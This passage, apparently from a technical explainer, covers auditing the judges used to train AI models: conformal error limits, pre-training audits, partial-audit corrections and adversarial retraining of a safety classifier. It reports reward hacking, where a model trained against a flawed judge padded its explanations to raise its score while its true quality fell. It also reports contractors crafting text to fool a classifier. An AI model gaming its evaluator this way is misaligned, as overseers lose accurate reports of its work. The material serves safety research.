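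The same idea works for audits. Suppose developers learn only whether a judge passed, meaning that the audit found no errors, and they stop at the first pass. Until then, they have learned from the labels only that every earlier version failed, so the labels cannot influence which version comes next. The union bound then gives an upper limit on $h$ of about $(3 + \log v)/k$ for up to $v$ versions. Showing that $h$ is below 1% takes about 600 labels for 20 versions, compared with 300 for a single version. A bare "fail" gives little help with repairing the judge, but once developers study the wrong outputs, those labels become training data and the next audit needs new ones.

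Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a contest on predicting photo quality and found little sign of overfitting to the test set, so such overfitting is not inevitable. But those participants were trying to build good classifiers, and a program that automatically searches for higher scores may overfit much more.

### Error limits for selected outputs

An audit measures the error rate at a threshold that developers have already chosen. Conformal prediction methods can instead use labelled examples to choose the threshold. They compare each new case with the labelled ones, and their guarantees hold for any underlying model, however inaccurate.

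Standard conformal prediction has the same weakness as overall accuracy, because its guarantee is an average over all cases. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows this with a set of molecules of which only 3% are active against HIV. The method gives each molecule a set of plausible labels, and at 90% confidence about 90% of these sets contained the true label. But among the molecules for which "active" was the only plausible label, about 80% were inactive. At 99% confidence, more than 35% still were. The method met its overall guarantee mainly by giving most molecules both labels, since a set with both labels always contains the true one.

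Jin and Candès's own method limits the expected share of errors among the selected cases. Suppose developers have 999 labelled outputs and 5,000 new ones from the same generator, and want at most 10% of the selected outputs to be wrong. A simple version works like this:

1. Pick a score threshold and count the labelled bad outputs above it. Suppose there is one.
2. Add one to the count as a safety margin and divide by 1,000. This gives 0.2%, so about ten of the 5,000 new outputs should be bad and still score above the threshold.
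3. Count all the new outputs above the threshold. If there are at least 100, the ten bad ones make up at most 10% of them.
4. Repeat for other thresholds and use the lowest one that passes. If none passes, select nothing.

The guarantee requires the labelled and new outputs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Fresh draws from an unchanged generator satisfy this. The 10% is an average over many repetitions, so a particular batch can be worse. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) builds on this method to give each selected case a set of plausible outcomes, with a guarantee that applies to the selected cases.

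Exchangeability fails when a search or a training run has used the judge to decide which outputs to produce. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) addresses this for proteins. A model learns from proteins with measured properties and then proposes new ones with high predicted values. Because the proposed proteins are distributed differently from the measured ones, the method weights each measured protein by its density ratio. If the search is five times as likely to propose a protein as the original sampling was, that protein counts five times. The method then gives a range for each new protein's true value. The range contains the true value at least 90% of the time on average, or at least as often as whatever rate the user picks.

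The guarantee has three requirements. The distribution of true properties for a given protein must be the same as before. The user must know or estimate how likely each protein was under both the original sampling and the search. And the search must produce only proteins that the original sampling could have produced. A trained language model can often meet the second requirement, because developers can compute an output's probability before and after training. A direct search that edits outputs may fail the second and third.

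In a test on fluorescent proteins, the ranges contained the true brightness at most 92.4% of the time for a target of 90%, so they were barely wider than necessary. But the ranges widened as the search favoured high predictions more strongly. When there were few labels and this preference was strong, many ranges covered every brightness in the dataset. In a second test, on proteins from the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, more than 17% of designs got an infinitely wide range when the preference was strongest.

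This happens because the new protein, whose label is unknown, also has a weight. With 900 labels and a 90% target, a protein that the search makes more than about 100 times as likely takes up over a tenth of the total weight, and the simpler version of the method then cannot rule out any value for its label. The guarantee holds under strong selection only because the method rules out few or no values for such outputs.

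The widths can still help developers decide how strongly to select. For red fluorescence, the average predicted brightness kept rising as the search became stronger, but beyond a moderate setting, the lower end of the range exceeded the brightness of an existing protein less and less often. Choosing a setting by the lower end of the range resembles pessimistic selection, since both avoid relying on high scores that the data do not support.

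### Auditing a judge before training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tests how well an audit before training can predict whether a judge is safe to train against. It uses a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A model has to explain the decisions by citing features, and its true score is highest when it cites all the relevant ones and no others. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to find every minimal set of features that settles a decision.

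The researchers built seven kinds of faulty judge. The outcome judge checks only that the explanation states the right decision. The sufficiency judge checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, and the recall judge checks whether any relevant feature is missing. Neither of these two penalises irrelevant features. Of the next three, one misreads citations at random, another confuses similar features, and the third uses a copy of the rules with one rule missing. The last is a language model that reads the explanation and extracts the cited features.

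The audit used 60 cases and generated explanations of known quality for them, including faithful ones, incomplete ones and ones padded with irrelevant features. A judge's selection error is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true scores, counting a tie in the judge's scores as half an error. The audit also recorded whether each judge was optimistic, scoring explanations too high on average, or pessimistic, scoring them too low.

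They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each judge for 150 steps. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| Judge | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule missing | 0.023 or 0.042 for two of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
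| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Language model | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Outcome | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Judges with a selection error of 0.09 or less did little or no harm, and all the others left the model worse than it started. In one run with the sufficiency judge, the judge's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three settled the decision. The audit had already shown that this judge preferred padded explanations to precise ones.

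Selection error alone does not predict how far the true score will fall in training. The outcome judge had by far the highest selection error, yet the true score fell only slightly. The model almost always stated the right decision, so this judge usually gave every explanation in a group full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Predicting this takes a short trial run as well as the audit. For the language-model judge, the audit was a better guide than the researchers' own guess. They expected the model to exploit that judge because its scores averaged 0.884 at the start of training, well above the explanations' true score. The audit found that the judge mostly ranked explanations correctly, and in the only run the researchers tried, it proved about as good as the exact judge.

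After the first set of runs, the researchers fitted a formula for the loss in true score relative to training with the exact judge:

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta \times \text{selection error} \times \text{share of steps with unequal rewards}.$$

The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic judges and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In a repeat of the experiment with different software and additional models, the constants dropped to 0.57 and 0.18. The sufficiency judge caused a loss in all ten repeat runs, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. None of the explanations tested accounts for the difference. An audit of this kind can show that a judge is dangerous and suggest how it will fail, but it can't yet be used to predict the size of the damage.

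It can also miss a loophole that none of its test explanations contains. The researchers included padding, which was the loophole the model learned. For a judge with unknown loopholes, they would also need samples of what the generator writes, which is why exposure accounts for the frequency of each pattern. Selection error is also an average over pairs, while best-of-n with a large $n$ depends on the few outputs with the highest scores.

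### Correcting training with partial audits

Labels can also correct the generator during training. Since the judge's verdicts alone cannot reveal accepted errors, Moya and colleagues add true labels for some of the accepted outputs. Let $g$ be the gradient of the acceptance rate, which is the direction that ordinary training follows, and let $a$ be the gradient of the probability of the errors that the audit found. Moving against $a$ makes those errors rarer, but it might make good outputs rarer too. The correction therefore uses only the part of $a$ that is at right angles to $g$:

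$$\text{update} = g - \lambda\left(a - \frac{a\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. For a small enough step, the correction leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged. If the judge accepts every good output, all accepted outputs are either good or errors, so any probability that the correction takes from the errors has to go to good outputs. In a small simulation without the right-angle adjustment, the correction at first reduced both.

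Auditing only some outputs can be enough. If developers audit a random quarter of the accepted outputs and count each error they find four times, the estimate of the direction is right on average, though noisier. Moya and colleagues tested partial auditing on their digit-replacement task:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No correction | 2.2% |
| Correction, a quarter of accepted outputs audited | 95.2% |
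| Correction, all accepted outputs audited | 97.2% |

This case was favourable for auditing because 30% of the model's practice examples were accepted errors before reinforcement learning. If only one accepted output in 100,000 were wrong, an audit of 1,000 would find no errors 99% of the time, leaving no basis for choosing the correction's direction. A correction that opposes errors in one version of the generator may also weaken or even reverse in a later version. The guarantee assumes accurate labels throughout.

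### Retraining the judge on its own errors

Another option is to repair the judge by adding the bad outputs it accepted to its training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, did this with a classifier that had to reject any story continuation from a language model in which a character got hurt. They paid contractors to write injurious continuations that the classifier scored as safe, then retrained it on them. They also added automatic paraphrases of these examples, and more examples that contractors wrote with a tool that suggested word changes to make the text score as safer.

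| Average time for a contractor to find an accepted error | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, but errors remained. The later ones tended to be milder, such as a death that the text only implied. Members of the research team found more blatant failures by using the same tool with other strategies, so the times reflect the contractors' strategies as much as the classifier's reliability. Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions, which suggests that these weaknesses had been there from the start.

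Random sampling had shown no improvement from one version of the classifier to the next. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 ordinary continuations and had each one labelled at least twice. Of the 2,447 that contained an injury, each version missed two or three. The classifier missed so few partly because its threshold was very strict, which also made it reject about a quarter of harmless continuations. The strictness did little harm here because the generator could try again, and human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

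Later results give mixed support for this kind of repair. Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuning made one judge more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to exploit. When they blocked one exploited pattern, training soon led to another. Retraining also depends on somebody finding the errors first, and no efficient method can find a well-hidden backdoor. And since a repaired judge accepts a different set of outputs, the audit has to start again with fresh labels.

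### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether repeated auditing and retraining is good enough depends on how much harm one accepted error can do. Paul Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a long period. If the inputs or outputs then change, the system may do badly for a while, but developers can collect new data and retrain it before the losses add up.

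Christiano makes this precise with three quantities. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost, $T$ the number of decisions, and $k$ the number of decisions that pass before new data can affect the system. The goal is a total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, on the order of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

The average loss per decision is then about $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, over a million decisions this is 1% of the worst case if $k$ is 10. If $k$ is 1,000, it equals the worst case and the bound gives no guarantee, so relabelling quickly matters as much as relabelling accurately.

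A standard theorem gives this bound for simple (convex) training problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but does not prove it. The argument also assumes that the training objective correctly measures the value of each decision. Retraining on labels that are wrong in the same way each time reinforces the mistake, so one commenter's view that existing techniques mostly solve the low-stakes problem seems too optimistic for work that people cannot evaluate. Christiano also warns that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes if people don't understand what AI systems are doing.

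When the stakes are high, good average performance is not enough, because a single failure can be catastrophic. If a judge will accept a million outputs and we want at most a 5% chance that any of them is a catastrophic error, the rate of such errors has to be below about one in 20 million. To establish this by random sampling, we would have to label 60 million outputs and find no such errors, then repeat the audit whenever the generator changed.

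Ziegler and colleagues therefore suggest measuring two things instead, the judge's failure rate on examples that people designed to fool it and the time it takes to find a new failure. Both can show that one judge is harder to fool than another, but neither puts an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe. Even with the retrained judge, a contractor using the tool could find about 18 accepted errors in an eight-hour day.
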